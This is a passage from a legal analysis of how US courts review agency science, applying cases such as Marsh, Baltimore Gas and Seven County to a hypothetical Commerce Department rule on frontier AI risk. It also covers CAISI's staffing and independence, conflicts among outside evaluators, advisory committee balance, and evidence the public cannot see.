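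### Page 378

In the passage that agencies quote, on page 378 of the official report, Stevens wrote that when specialists "express conflicting views", an agency must have "discretion to rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts", even if a court would have found the other side more persuasive.

Each part of that sentence is a condition. Specialists must actually disagree, so an agency cannot rely on Marsh if everyone with relevant knowledge thinks it is wrong. The experts must be the agency's own. The Corps's were, although Stevens also gave the Corps credit for hiring outsiders, because it "did not simply rely on its own experts." The experts must be qualified, presumably on the question in dispute. Their opinions must also be reasonable, which a judge can check only by reading what they wrote and the views they were answering.

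In his next sentence, Stevens warned that courts "should not automatically defer" to an agency without "carefully reviewing the record" and satisfying themselves that the agency made a reasoned decision. Otherwise, he wrote, judicial review would become "generally meaningless". Read literally, the warning is narrower than people sometimes suggest, because it concerns an agency that declines to reopen a finished study and cites the need for finality. But Stevens applied it more broadly. He spent the last seven pages of his opinion going through the biologists' claims and the Corps's answers one at a time, and he wrote that the Corps had a duty to take "a hard look at the proffered evidence" whatever it concluded.

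The agency must examine the contrary evidence, but it may then disbelieve it. A court defers to the agency's conclusion but checks for itself whether the agency examined the evidence. If the office answered the laureate with "our experts disagree", it would be claiming the deference in Stevens's first sentence without doing the examination the second requires. In Marsh, the Corps conceded what was right in the memorandum, supplied the number missing from it and asked outsiders to check the underlying study.

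Some of what the Supreme Court forgave in Marsh would be riskier in a rulemaking. The Corps could write its answer three months into the lawsuit because it was still deciding whether to reopen its study. An office defending a final rule could not add to its record that way. Stevens also excused the Corps's silence about the soil maps, partly because two earlier studies had used water samples, and he noted that nobody had complained about the maps before suing. But in a rulemaking, the laureate's complaint would already be in the office's files as a comment.

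### What became of the dam

The Corps never finished Elk Creek Dam. *A creek runs through it* (Freeman, 2008) reports that work ended in January 1988, with the dam at about a third of its planned height. In 1987 the Ninth Circuit had also ruled that the Corps had failed to study the combined effects of all three dams, and the government did not ask the Supreme Court to review that ruling. The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place in *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Marsh* (1989), a one-page order issued after the Supreme Court's decision. James Burns, the trial judge who had first sided with the Corps, later wrote that the government's reasons "still continue to baffle me".

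The Corps published a second supplement in 1991 and asked Burns to let construction resume. By then, the American Fisheries Society had reported that the area's wild coho salmon and summer steelhead were in danger of extinction, and two federal land agencies had found that even the unfinished dam unreasonably harmed the river's fish. The Corps was counting on hatcheries to replace the fish lost to the dam, but the agencies pointed to newer research in which hatchery fish weakened wild stocks by breeding with them. In *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Marsh* (U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, 1994), Burns accepted the new study of combined effects. But, citing the Supreme Court's opinion, he held that the Corps had failed to take a hard look at the new evidence, because it had neither disputed the Society's or the agencies' conclusions nor explained why they didn't matter.

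The Corps won and then lost under the same precedent, over the same dam, within five years. The scientific dispute was arguably easier for the Corps the first time, but the more obvious difference is that in 1986 it had responded to the scientific objections. The Ninth Circuit's *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Marsh* (1995) went further than Burns by also finding the study of combined effects inadequate.

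The Corps cut a notch through the dam in August 2008 and moved the creek into a new channel a month later, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Elk Creek*. It did this partly to help coho, which were by then federally listed as threatened. The memorandum's main warnings had been about chinook, so the Corps' decision to notch the dam does not prove the memorandum right.

### From an environmental study to a rule

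Marsh concerned the Corps's decision not to write another supplement to an environmental study. The statute requires agencies to study environmental harm but leaves them free to go ahead anyway. The case did not involve a rule, and no company faced a penalty.

The principle nonetheless extended easily to rules, because Stevens applied arbitrary-and-capricious review, which covers rules too, rather than a test taken from NEPA. He also cited an earlier case about a rule on nuclear waste to support the idea that courts should defer on scientific questions. His reason for deferring, that an agency's specialists understand technical documents better than judges do, applies as much to a safety standard as to a dam.

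Two later cases resemble the AI problem. In Cellular Phone Taskforce v. FCC (2000), objectors argued that the Federal Communications Commission's exposure limits ignored possible harm from radio waves too weak to heat the body. The Second Circuit upheld the limits, reasoning that courts should defer most when the evidence conflicts at the frontiers of science. In Alaska Oil & Gas Association v. Pritzker (2016), the oil industry challenged a rule that listed a population of bearded seals as threatened because climate models projected a loss of sea ice by the end of the century. The Ninth Circuit upheld the rule. It said judges must defer to an agency's reading of complex data if the agency reasonably explains its approach and "discloses the limitations of that approach" (quoted in Feldman and Nichols, *NEPA's Scientific and Information Standards*).

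The seal case is probably the better guide for an office that has to forecast what AI models will be able to do in three years. The agency could rely on projections of conditions in 2100, as long as it was open about how uncertain they were.

### Predictions about nuclear waste

The nuclear case that Stevens cited is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had issued a table of the environmental effects of fueling a typical reactor for a year, for licensing boards to use whenever they considered a new plant. The table assumed that nuclear waste, once sealed in an underground salt bed, would never leak. The Commission admitted that it could not be certain of this, because water might get in through a fault in the rock or after someone drilled into the site. The Commission called the evidence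 that it could find a suitable site "tentative but favorable".

The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down because boards could not take this uncertainty into account. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (McChesney, 1983) points out that this was the second time it had reversed that court over the same rule. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Commission was "making predictions, within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science", and that a court reviewing that kind of judgment "must generally be at its most deferential".

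An office writing an AI rule could fittingly quote that phrase too, but it was the last of O'Connor's three reasons for upholding the assumption. Her first was that the assumption had the limited purpose of giving licensing boards a number to use, while the Commission was choosing an actual disposal method elsewhere. Her second was that the Commission had made the rest of the table deliberately pessimistic. It assumed, for example, that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before anyone sealed the repository, so a pessimistic figure in one row offset an optimistic one in another. O'Connor also noted that no party seriously disputed that safe storage was more likely than not, and that the Commission's staff had modeled what would happen if the repository failed.

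If the office put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent and relied mainly on that figure to keep a model off the market, it would be predicting at the frontiers of science. But the figure would serve a major purpose rather than a limited one, nothing else in the rule would balance it, and the laureate would dispute it directly. O'Connor's opinion would still help the office, but less than the quotation suggests.

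The Commission later found that a permanent repository would be available when the country needed one, though there still isn't one for waste from American power plants. In New York v. NRC (2012), the D.C. Circuit threw out that finding, chiefly because the Commission had not examined the environmental effects of never building a repository. In the 1983 case, by contrast, the Commission had won after working through how its prediction might fail.

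### The Ninth Circuit tries to stop judging science

Many AI developers have their headquarters in California, so a challenge to an AI rule could well reach the Ninth Circuit. That court has varied in how closely it examines agency science. Blumm and Hall (2014) describe its stricter period in *Lands Council, Karuk Tribe, and the Great Environmental Divide*. In a 2005 case, the Forest Service had predicted soil conditions in a logging area using a spreadsheet model and samples from elsewhere in the forest, and the court ruled that it had to check the model in the logging area itself. In another, the court faulted the Service for thinning old forest without first showing that the species living there would be safe. Judge Margaret McKeown dissented from the second decision, arguing that her colleagues had replaced the arbitrary-and-capricious test with a harsher one.

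In Lands Council v. McNair (2008), eleven of the court's judges sat together to settle the matter and unanimously agreed with her. The Forest Service planned selective logging on 3,829 acres of a national forest in Idaho. Environmental groups objected that it had not shown that its method for predicting the effect on the flammulated owl was reliable, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Lands Council v. McNair* (2008). Judge Milan Smith replied that the groups wanted the court "to act as a panel of scientists" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ninth Circuit Overrules Ecology Center*). He declined to set fixed rules for how the Service must prove its predictions.

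Smith also wrote that an agency need not list every scientific uncertainty in its analysis, because experts in every field routinely disagree and the burden might stop the agency from acting. But it must respond when outsiders raise a significant uncertainty and give reasonable support for it. An AI office could rely on the first rule if someone complained that it had left out a minor dispute over a benchmark, while the laureate would rely on the office's duty to respond.

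A senior official who had overseen the Forest Service called the ruling the most important of its kind in two decades, but Blumm and Hall found little evidence of a new era. They noted that in 2012 another large panel of the same court ruled against the Service in a mining case while barely mentioning Lands Council. That case was mostly about a duty to consult wildlife agencies, so it is weak evidence about deference to science. Feldman and Nichols have better evidence because they reviewed the federal decisions after November 2010 that cited Lands Council. They concluded in 2017 that the ruling had been "a course correction" and that judges in several circuits still closely examined an agency's data and models when challengers gave them good reason to.

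### Seven County

The broadest recent endorsement of deference is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after writing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit thought the board should have said more about the extra drilling and refining that the railroad would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, with no dissents. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, called deference the central principle of review under NEPA.

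One passage applies beyond railroads. Kavanaugh called it "black-letter administrative law" that judges must be most deferential when an agency makes "speculative assessments or predictive or scientific judgments". He cited Baltimore Gas, Marsh and State Farm, the seatbelt case. When skeptics call forecasts of AI catastrophe speculative, as they regularly do, the office could now answer that courts also defer to reasonable speculation.

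Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. According to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), it "perhaps clarified, perhaps modified, or perhaps announced entirely new standards". Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, think it ended the modern era of environmental law, at least for NEPA.

A developer would try to confine the case to NEPA, and the opinion offers plenty of support for that. Kavanaugh repeatedly stressed that NEPA is "purely procedural" and contrasted it with statutes such as the Clean Air Act that limit what an agency may decide. Most of the deference in the case went to the board's choice of how much to study. He also noted in a footnote that a company whose project an agency rejects can still argue that the agency weighed environmental harm too heavily under its own statute. A developer whose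 model the office refused to license would be in much the same position.

The developer would also cite Ohio v. EPA (2024), in which the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution rule because the agency had probably failed to answer one objection properly. The vote was five to four, and four of the five justices in the majority joined the Seven County majority a year later. The two decisions can be reconciled because the railroad board had explained why it stopped its analysis where it did, while the EPA, in the majority's view, had not given a serious objection a reasoned answer.

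### The Fifth Circuit looks harder

Judges on the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, have long held that a court must "steep" itself in the technical material enough to see whether the agency reasoned its way to a decision. Feldman and Nichols quote that word from a 1989 case about water pollution. The court's judges have lately sounded much tougher, and in 2021 a panel wrote that arbitrary-and-capricious review has "serious bite".

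That panel was considering the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to let a company sell flavored liquids for e-cigarettes. The FDA wanted strong evidence that the flavors helped smokers quit, enough to outweigh their appeal to teenagers. In January 2024 the full Fifth Circuit ruled ten to six against the FDA because it found that the agency had misled applicants about the studies they would need. Most other appeals courts had upheld similar refusals. In FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously set the Fifth Circuit's ruling aside. It found that the FDA had not changed its standards for scientific evidence in the way the Fifth Circuit thought, and it sent one remaining question back to that court.

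A Fifth Circuit panel examined agency science even more closely in a case about the abortion drug mifepristone. The FDA had relaxed several restrictions on the drug in 2016. In August 2023 the panel found that decision probably arbitrary, partly because the agency had relied on studies of the individual changes and cited none that examined them all together. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2024 because the doctors who sued lacked standing, and it did not rule on the science.

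The Supreme Court has overturned two of the Fifth Circuit's most aggressive decisions about science, though only one of them because the lower court got the agency's reasoning wrong. But the Supreme Court cannot take every case, and some Fifth Circuit decisions against agencies stand. In Chamber of Commerce v. SEC (2023), the Fifth Circuit faulted a rule on share buybacks because the Securities and Exchange Commission had not properly addressed comments about the rule's costs and benefits. The Fifth Circuit later canceled the rule, and that result stood. A developer based in Texas would have an obvious reason to challenge an AI rule in the Fifth Circuit, which covers the state.

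### How often agencies win

Agencies win most of these cases. Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, studied published appeals court rulings on the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board from 1996 to 2006 and found that judges voted for the agency about 64 percent of the time. Richard Pierce (2011), in *What Do the Studies of Judicial Review of Agency Actions Mean?*, reviewed research on several legal tests and found that courts upheld roughly 70 percent of agency actions, with little difference between tests. The rate may be higher when the challenge is to an agency's environmental study. The Breakthrough Institute (2024), in *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, counted 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 and found that agencies won about 80 percent.

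Miles and Sunstein's main interest was politics. They generally classed a decision as liberal if a company had challenged it and as conservative if an environmental group or a union had. They then compared how often the judges whom each party's presidents had appointed voted to uphold it:

| | Liberal agency decisions | Conservative agency decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic appointees | 72% | 55% |
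| Republican appointees | 58% | 72% |

Democratic appointees were thus 17 percentage points more likely to uphold a decision that matched their party's leaning, and Republican appointees 14 points. The gap widened when all three judges on a panel came from the same party. Even judges who presumably disliked a decision upheld it more often than not, so politics did not dominate, but a shift of that size could easily decide a close case.

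By this method, a strict AI rule that a developer challenged would count as liberal, and a decision to drop the rule would count as conservative. AI may not divide judges in the same way, since members of both parties are sponsoring the bills. The figures are also old, and they cover two agencies that were already politically contentious.

Win rates also depend heavily on which cases end up in court and on how carefully an agency worked. New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity tracked suits over the first Trump administration's regulatory policies and found that the government had prevailed in only about 22 percent. The institute lowered that figure by counting policies that agencies withdrew after being sued as losses, but the gap from Pierce's 70 percent is too large for this to explain all of it. Many of those agencies had acted quickly and given little explanation for their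 decisions.

### Whether judges should defer this much

Law professor Emily Hammond Meazell made the best-known case against the extra deference that courts derived from Baltimore Gas, which critics call super deference. In *Super Deference, the Science Obsession, and Judicial Review as Translation of Agency Science* (2011), she argues that judges treat science as a separate domain beyond their understanding. Most decisions that an agency labels scientific also involve policy choices, such as how much evidence is enough or which mistake would be worse. If courts defer more to anything labeled scientific, agencies have a reason to present their policy choices as science. She wants judges to translate agency science by making the agency explain it until a generalist can follow it, then restating it in the opinion for everyone else.

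Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule defend light review in *Thin Rationality Review* (2016). They argue that an agency has limited time, money and information, and can't know in advance whether another year of study would be worth the delay. At some point the evidence runs out and the agency has to choose. A court that then demands a reason for choosing one number over the next is asking for something that doesn't exist. They want judges to check only that the agency had sensible grounds for deciding when and how it did, and they think the Supreme Court already does this. By their count, agencies had won at least 92 percent of the 64 arbitrariness challenges the Court had decided since its 1982 term.

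That count probably overstates how far courts defer. The Supreme Court picks its cases, often to correct a lower court that ruled against the government. Nearly every challenge ends in the appeals courts, where agencies do much worse. Deferential review would also protect an office run by skeptics that dropped the AI rule after a quick look at the evidence, which people who like the doctrine for protecting rules may not welcome.

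Meazell's approach also has a drawback. Closer review gives judges' politics more room to affect the outcome, and Miles and Sunstein thought their results supported a softer test. Meazell might reply that translation requires a clearer explanation from the agency but leaves its choice alone. That is partly convincing, but the Fifth Circuit also said it was only asking for explanations.

Gersen and Vermeule seem right that no amount of study this year would tell the office whether the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent or 1 in 10,000. Meazell seems right that picking 2 percent is then largely a policy choice, and that calling it a scientific finding would hide this from the court and the public. The office could say openly that the evidence fits a wide range of probabilities and explain why it chose to act anyway. That explanation would have a decent chance with either kind of judge, while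 saying only "our experts estimate 2 percent" would need a judge who agrees with Gersen and Vermeule.

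## Which experts an agency may rely on

A judge reviewing an agency's risk estimate will want to know which experts it came from. Marsh protects an agency that relies on its "own qualified experts", but the opinion doesn't define "own" or "qualified". The agency in that case, the Army Corps of Engineers, had been building dams for generations and had its own specialists. An office writing the first federal AI safety rule would have a small staff, and the people who know most about the models work for the companies it would regulate.

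### Whose experts are the agency's "own"

An agency may rely on outside experts. In Marsh, the Court credited the Corps for hiring two, and agencies have long used university scientists and consulting firms. But the agency must make the decision itself. In U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC (2004), the Federal Communications Commission had let state regulators decide which parts of their networks phone companies must share with competitors. The D.C. Circuit held that the Commission could collect facts and advice from outsiders but could not let them make the decision unless Congress had authorized it.

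Roughly speaking, outside work becomes the agency's own when the agency has checked it, adopted it and can defend it. If the Commerce office copied a contractor's danger threshold into its rule and could not explain the number when the laureate challenged it, the office would be relying on someone else's expert.

CAISI wanted to bring in experts through federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits, according to Executive Gov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. A guest researcher may still draw a salary from a university or a company. CAISI could use that person's analysis, but it should record who paid for the work and which federal employee reviewed it.

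### Who is "qualified"

The most important factor in choosing an expert is whether the expertise fits the question. Delaware Department of Natural Resources v. EPA (2015) concerned an Environmental Protection Agency rule that let backup generators run without pollution controls for up to 100 hours a year, partly to keep the electric grid reliable. When commenters disputed that reasoning, the EPA replied that grid reliability was outside its expertise, yet it had not obtained the views of the federal energy regulator. The D.C. Circuit struck down that part of the rule. No court requires a particular degree, however, and the rules that judges use to screen expert witnesses at trial do not govern rulemaking.

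Someone who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks is highly qualified to judge whether models can plan, but not whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen. The same is true of the office's machine-learning staff, so for a rule about biological weapons, the office would need somebody who has worked with pathogens.

Strong opinions do not disqualify an expert. In Association of National Advertisers v. FTC (1979), the D.C. Circuit held that even the official who decides a rulemaking must step aside only on a clear showing of an "unalterably closed mind". An official who had signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, or dismissed it, could therefore help write the rule. Financial interests deserve more care. They don't automatically make an expert's work unusable, but a court will trust the work less if the agency hid those interests.

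The office should therefore put each important expert's analysis, relevant experience and financial ties into the administrative record. It should also state which models each expert tested and when, since a finding about a model from early 2025 may be weak evidence about one from late 2026.

### CAISI's staff, money and independence

CAISI is the obvious in-house source of expertise. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory with a long record in measurement. The administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

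CAISI is very small for its job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million for fiscal 2026 because it includes part of a loan from a federal technology fund. The president requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, and $26 million for a bare minimum. IFP advocates a bigger CAISI, but the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, also told a House hearing in January that CAISI could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

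The center has also lost people. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Turnover is not a legal defect, but the response to comments may come a year after the tests. If the people who ran the tests have left by then, the center may struggle to answer a detailed criticism of the method.

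The larger worry is the center's independence. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and the national cyber director. The Associated Press, citing two former officials, later described an informal arrangement in which the center's officials report to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings the AI industry dislikes. Others think the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

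White House supervision is lawful in itself. In Sierra Club v. Costle (1981), the D.C. Circuit upheld an air-pollution rule despite meetings with White House staff late in the rulemaking, because the rule had enough support in the record. A challenger would need evidence that someone changed a finding or that the office hid one. The office could protect itself by leaving the center's technical report unchanged after the center's staff sign it and putting any policy disagreement in a separate document.

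That may be difficult at the moment. In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and the Associated Press found in November that the center had stopped. It still publishes methods. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST requested comments on a draft about measuring uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's name for AI.) A rule about weapons would depend heavily on that measurement. The office could more easily defend the results if it used a method that had already been through public comment.

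In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a bill passes, a Commerce Secretary could presumably reorganize the center during a rulemaking.

### Other agencies and the national laboratories

No AI office will have its own virologists and weapons designers. IFP expects CAISI to work with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to build its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Staff at the Energy Department's national laboratories are probably the best qualified people in the country on some of these questions, and they can work with classified material.

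An agency that relies on outside experts must still check their work. In Ergon-West Virginia v. EPA (2018), a small refinery had asked the EPA to exempt it from a renewable-fuel requirement. The EPA refused on the Energy Department's recommendation, even though the refinery had pointed out errors in the department's scoring. The Fourth Circuit held that the EPA could not adopt the recommendation without addressing those errors. The Federal Communications Commission later lost a case on radio-wave safety for relying in much the same way on brief assurances from the Food and Drug Administration. So the AI office would need the laboratory's actual analysis, and it would have to answer the laureate's criticisms of that analysis even if its own staff could not have done the work themselves.

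Some national laboratories have the further advantage of being federally funded research and development centers, which outside organizations run under long-term government contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends such centers, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors for the voluntary federal testing program. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The Federation objects that, in the current program, the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the classified threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. A court would not reject evidence for that reason alone, but the evidence would be much harder to attack if a second team repeated the tests.

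### Contractors, licensed evaluators and developers

Private evaluators know the newest models well, but many of them earn their living from the companies that make those models. Courts have been fairly tolerant of contractors' conflicts of interest when the agency supervised the work closely. In 1998, the Tenth Circuit upheld an environmental study for a Colorado highway project, even though the firm that prepared it stood to win later design work, because the government's oversight had protected the study's integrity.

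One AI example is DualChem, a benchmark that the data company Scale AI released in October for judging the risk that models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. DualChem may still be a very good test, but if the Commerce office relied on it, the office should disclose Meta's stake and show that federal chemists had checked the questions.

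The July text of the US House's FRONTIER Act sets different conflict rules for two kinds of outside firm. Every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result.

The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether the framework is good enough. To get a license, an organization would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit its methods and its staff's technical qualifications. The licensing rules would have to require it to report its funding sources and audit its own personnel. A senior person would sign each assessment, certifying that the organization was qualified and had no conflicts. The Under Secretary would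 have to revoke the license if new technology made the organization's methods obsolete. Congress's audit office would report every year on how independent these organizations were.

Even so, the developer would choose its own evaluator, and presumably pay it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would address this by having the government assign a second evaluator once enough good ones exist. ARI thinks there is no healthy market for such evaluators yet, and that the government must do the examinations itself until there is. The July text would also make licensed organizations immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. That might attract more firms into the business, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful.

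These assessments would arrive too late for the first rules, which would be due within 180 days, because developers would not need an evaluator until a year after the first suitable one was licensed. The bill's expert panels, each covering one or more specific catastrophic risks, would advise only on granting and revoking licenses. The Under Secretary would therefore have to find other authority, or set up an ordinary advisory committee, to ask experts whether a danger is real.

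Developers know the most about their own models, so ARI would give them a say in federal standards, but it warns that "input is different from authorship." Regulators often depend on data from the companies they regulate. The Food and Drug Administration can rely on manufacturers' trials when it approves drugs because it gets the underlying data and its own statisticians reanalyze them. A developer's summary that its model is safe, or dangerous, is much weaker evidence than test results the office can reproduce. Evidence against the developer's interest, such as an admission that its safeguards failed, is more persuasive. However, a warning about danger can also be in a large company's interest if the resulting rule would hurt smaller rivals more.

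### When leaders overrule the experts

The Secretary of Commerce might decide against what CAISI's scientists recommend. The Supreme Court has already heard a case about a Commerce Secretary who overrode his department's experts. In 2018 Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, against the advice of experts at the Census Bureau. They thought the question would discourage some households from responding, and that existing government records would give more accurate citizenship data. Those records did not cover about 35 million people, and the Bureau proposed to estimate their citizenship with a statistical model it had not yet developed.

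In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), five justices thought Ross could reasonably reject this advice because Congress had given the choice to him, not the Bureau, and each option had uncertainties. But Chief Justice Roberts, one of the five, joined the other four justices in sending the decision back because Ross had not given his real reason. Ross had said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents suggested that he had wanted the question from the start and had gone looking for a department to request it. The administration soon dropped the question.

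A Secretary who overrules CAISI therefore needs an honest explanation more than the staff's agreement. The Secretary could accept a finding that a model helps amateurs make weapons and still decide that a licensing rule would cost too much. But it would be dishonest to tell the public that the science was inconclusive if the actual reason was a promise to the industry. Marsh would not help much in either case, because the Secretary would be rejecting the agency's own experts instead of relying on them. The Secretary would have to defend the decision as an exercise of the power to make policy.

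The July text of the FRONTIER Act would write this arrangement into law for emergency orders. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security before suspending a model but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. If the Secretary had published methods for judging such risks, a final order would have to include a technical assessment using those methods. A court could then compare the assessment with the decision.

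An agency can rely less on policy discretion when a statute requires it to follow the science. In Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA (2000), the EPA was setting a health goal for chloroform, a by-product of disinfecting drinking water. The Safe Drinking Water Act required it to use the best available peer-reviewed science. In March 1998 the agency announced that chloroform probably causes cancer only above a certain dose, and it considered a goal of 300 parts per billion. Nine months later it set the goal at zero, the usual figure for carcinogens, because it wanted to consult its science advisers further before breaking with past practice. The D.C. Circuit threw out the goal, holding that the EPA could not set aside the best evidence it had because better evidence might come later, since that is always possible. In 2006 the agency set the goal at 70 parts per billion.

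The case would count against an AI office that banned a model "pending further study" after its own tests found no meaningful uplift, and equally against an office run by skeptics that dismissed its own finding of danger because the field was young. But the July FRONTIER text doesn't require an agency to use the best available science, so either office could try to argue that the case doesn't apply. Under State Farm, it would still have to explain why its decision conflicts with its own finding.

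Executive Order 14303 of May 2025, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", addresses some of the same issues within the executive branch. It directs agencies to acknowledge and document the uncertainty in the science they use, including how uncertainty in one part of a model affects the result. Agencies should publish the data and models behind important decisions, subject to protections for national security and confidential business information. They should also consider dissenting scientific views and protect employees who raise them. Under the order, the office would publish the 2 percent estimate with its range, the assumptions behind it and the ways it might be wrong.

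The order gives dissenters limited protection. It requires agencies to consider dissent but generally does not require them to publish each staff objection. It also puts a senior political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations. Many scientists have criticized this because the appointee may be the person they disagree with. A developer cannot sue to enforce the order, because it creates no legal rights, but could still quote it to a judge as the government's own description of good practice.

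### Advisory committees and the balance requirement

An office that lacked experts could convene a committee of them. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most groups that an agency sets up or manages for collective advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. Such a committee normally needs a charter, open meetings and public records. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions it will perform. The agency must also prevent the official who appoints the members, or any special interest, from inappropriately influencing the advice.

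The balance requirement does not mean equal numbers of skeptics and concerned experts. A committee on whether AI models help people make pathogens needs mostly biologists and people who test models, and could reasonably include someone who doubts that the models help much. A committee of twelve would be easy to attack if all its members had signed the extinction statement, or if all of them called the danger fiction.

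The most prominent recent test concerns vaccines. In June 2025 the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on immunization and replaced them with his own choices, several known for criticizing vaccines. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in Massachusetts. In March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy found that the new committee probably violated the balance requirement. By his count, only 6 of its 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. He suspended 13 appointments, the new committee's votes, and changes the agency had made to the childhood vaccine schedule without consulting the committee.

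That preliminary ruling came from one trial judge and binds no other court. Courts also disagree about whether they can enforce the balance requirement at all. The First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, held in 2020 that they can, in a case about the EPA's science advisers. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, refused in 2008 to review the balance of a committee on trade because it found no legal standard for deciding which viewpoints belonged there. A challenge to the balance of an AI committee would therefore have a better chance in the First Circuit than in the Ninth.

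An agency that loses such a case may be unable to use the experts' report. In 1994 the Eleventh Circuit barred the Fish and Wildlife Service from using a report on a rare sturgeon because it came from a scientific advisory committee that had not followed the Act. An AI office that based its rule on a report with the same defect might have to start again. The issue could come up soon, because the White House says President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include several technology executives.

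Agencies have ways around the Act. It does not cover an official who consults experts one at a time, and it generally does not cover a panel that a contractor selects and runs. The D.C. Circuit held the latter in Food Chemical News v. Young (1990), which concerned a food-safety panel that a scientific society had assembled for the Food and Drug Administration. These routes are quicker, but the agency could still have to explain to a judge why every expert it consulted agreed with it.

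### Evidence the public cannot see

An agency may be unable to use an expert's work, however good, if it cannot disclose it. Portland Cement concerned pollution limits for new cement plants. The EPA had relied on tests of existing plants but did not release the details of how it ran them until after it had issued the rule. A manufacturer then found what it considered serious errors. The D.C. Circuit ruled that an agency may not base a rule on data that, to a "critical degree, is known only to the agency."

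American Radio Relay League v. FCC (2008) applied this to studies that an agency had published only in part. The Commission had written rules for internet service over power lines, and amateur radio operators feared the service would drown out their signals. The Commission relied on five studies by its staff and released them with passages blacked out. The court ordered it to release the rest of the studies it had relied on, because an agency can't use parts of a study and hide others that might count against its rule.

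Much of the best evidence on frontier AI is of this kind. For instance, a developer might publish a report arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, ask a nonprofit evaluator to review it, and show the evaluator some examples withheld from the public version. After seeing them, the evaluator might conclude that the developer monitors its models less well than the public report suggests.

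Suppose the Commerce office cited this review to justify a rule that required stronger monitoring. The developer would know what the examples were, but a rival developer would not, nor would the laureate, who might have an innocent explanation for them. The office may not have seen them either, and would then be relying on the evaluator's reading of them. Both problems would be serious if the examples were central to the rule. The risk would be much smaller if the office had enough public evidence and mentioned the review only as support, because Portland Cement is about critical data.

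The office could ask the developer to release the examples with the sensitive details removed, or it could run and publish its own monitoring tests on models anyone can use. It could also let commenters' lawyers and outside experts read confidential files after promising not to share them, as the Federal Communications Commission has done with telephone companies' business data. That would work well for rival developers, who can afford lawyers, but less well for an academic who wants to discuss the evidence openly.

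Classified evidence is harder to handle. Section 553 exempts military and foreign affairs functions from notice and comment, but a general safety rule for commercial models would not fit easily within that exemption. Judges sometimes read classified files in private, mostly in cases about sanctions and terrorism. The D.C. Circuit and then the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok on the public evidence, without relying on the government's classified filings. An AI office would be wise to build a public case that is sufficient without classified evidence. For emergency orders, the July FRONTIER text requires more disclosure than many national security laws. A developer that requested a hearing would get all the information the Secretary had relied on, with no exception for secrets.

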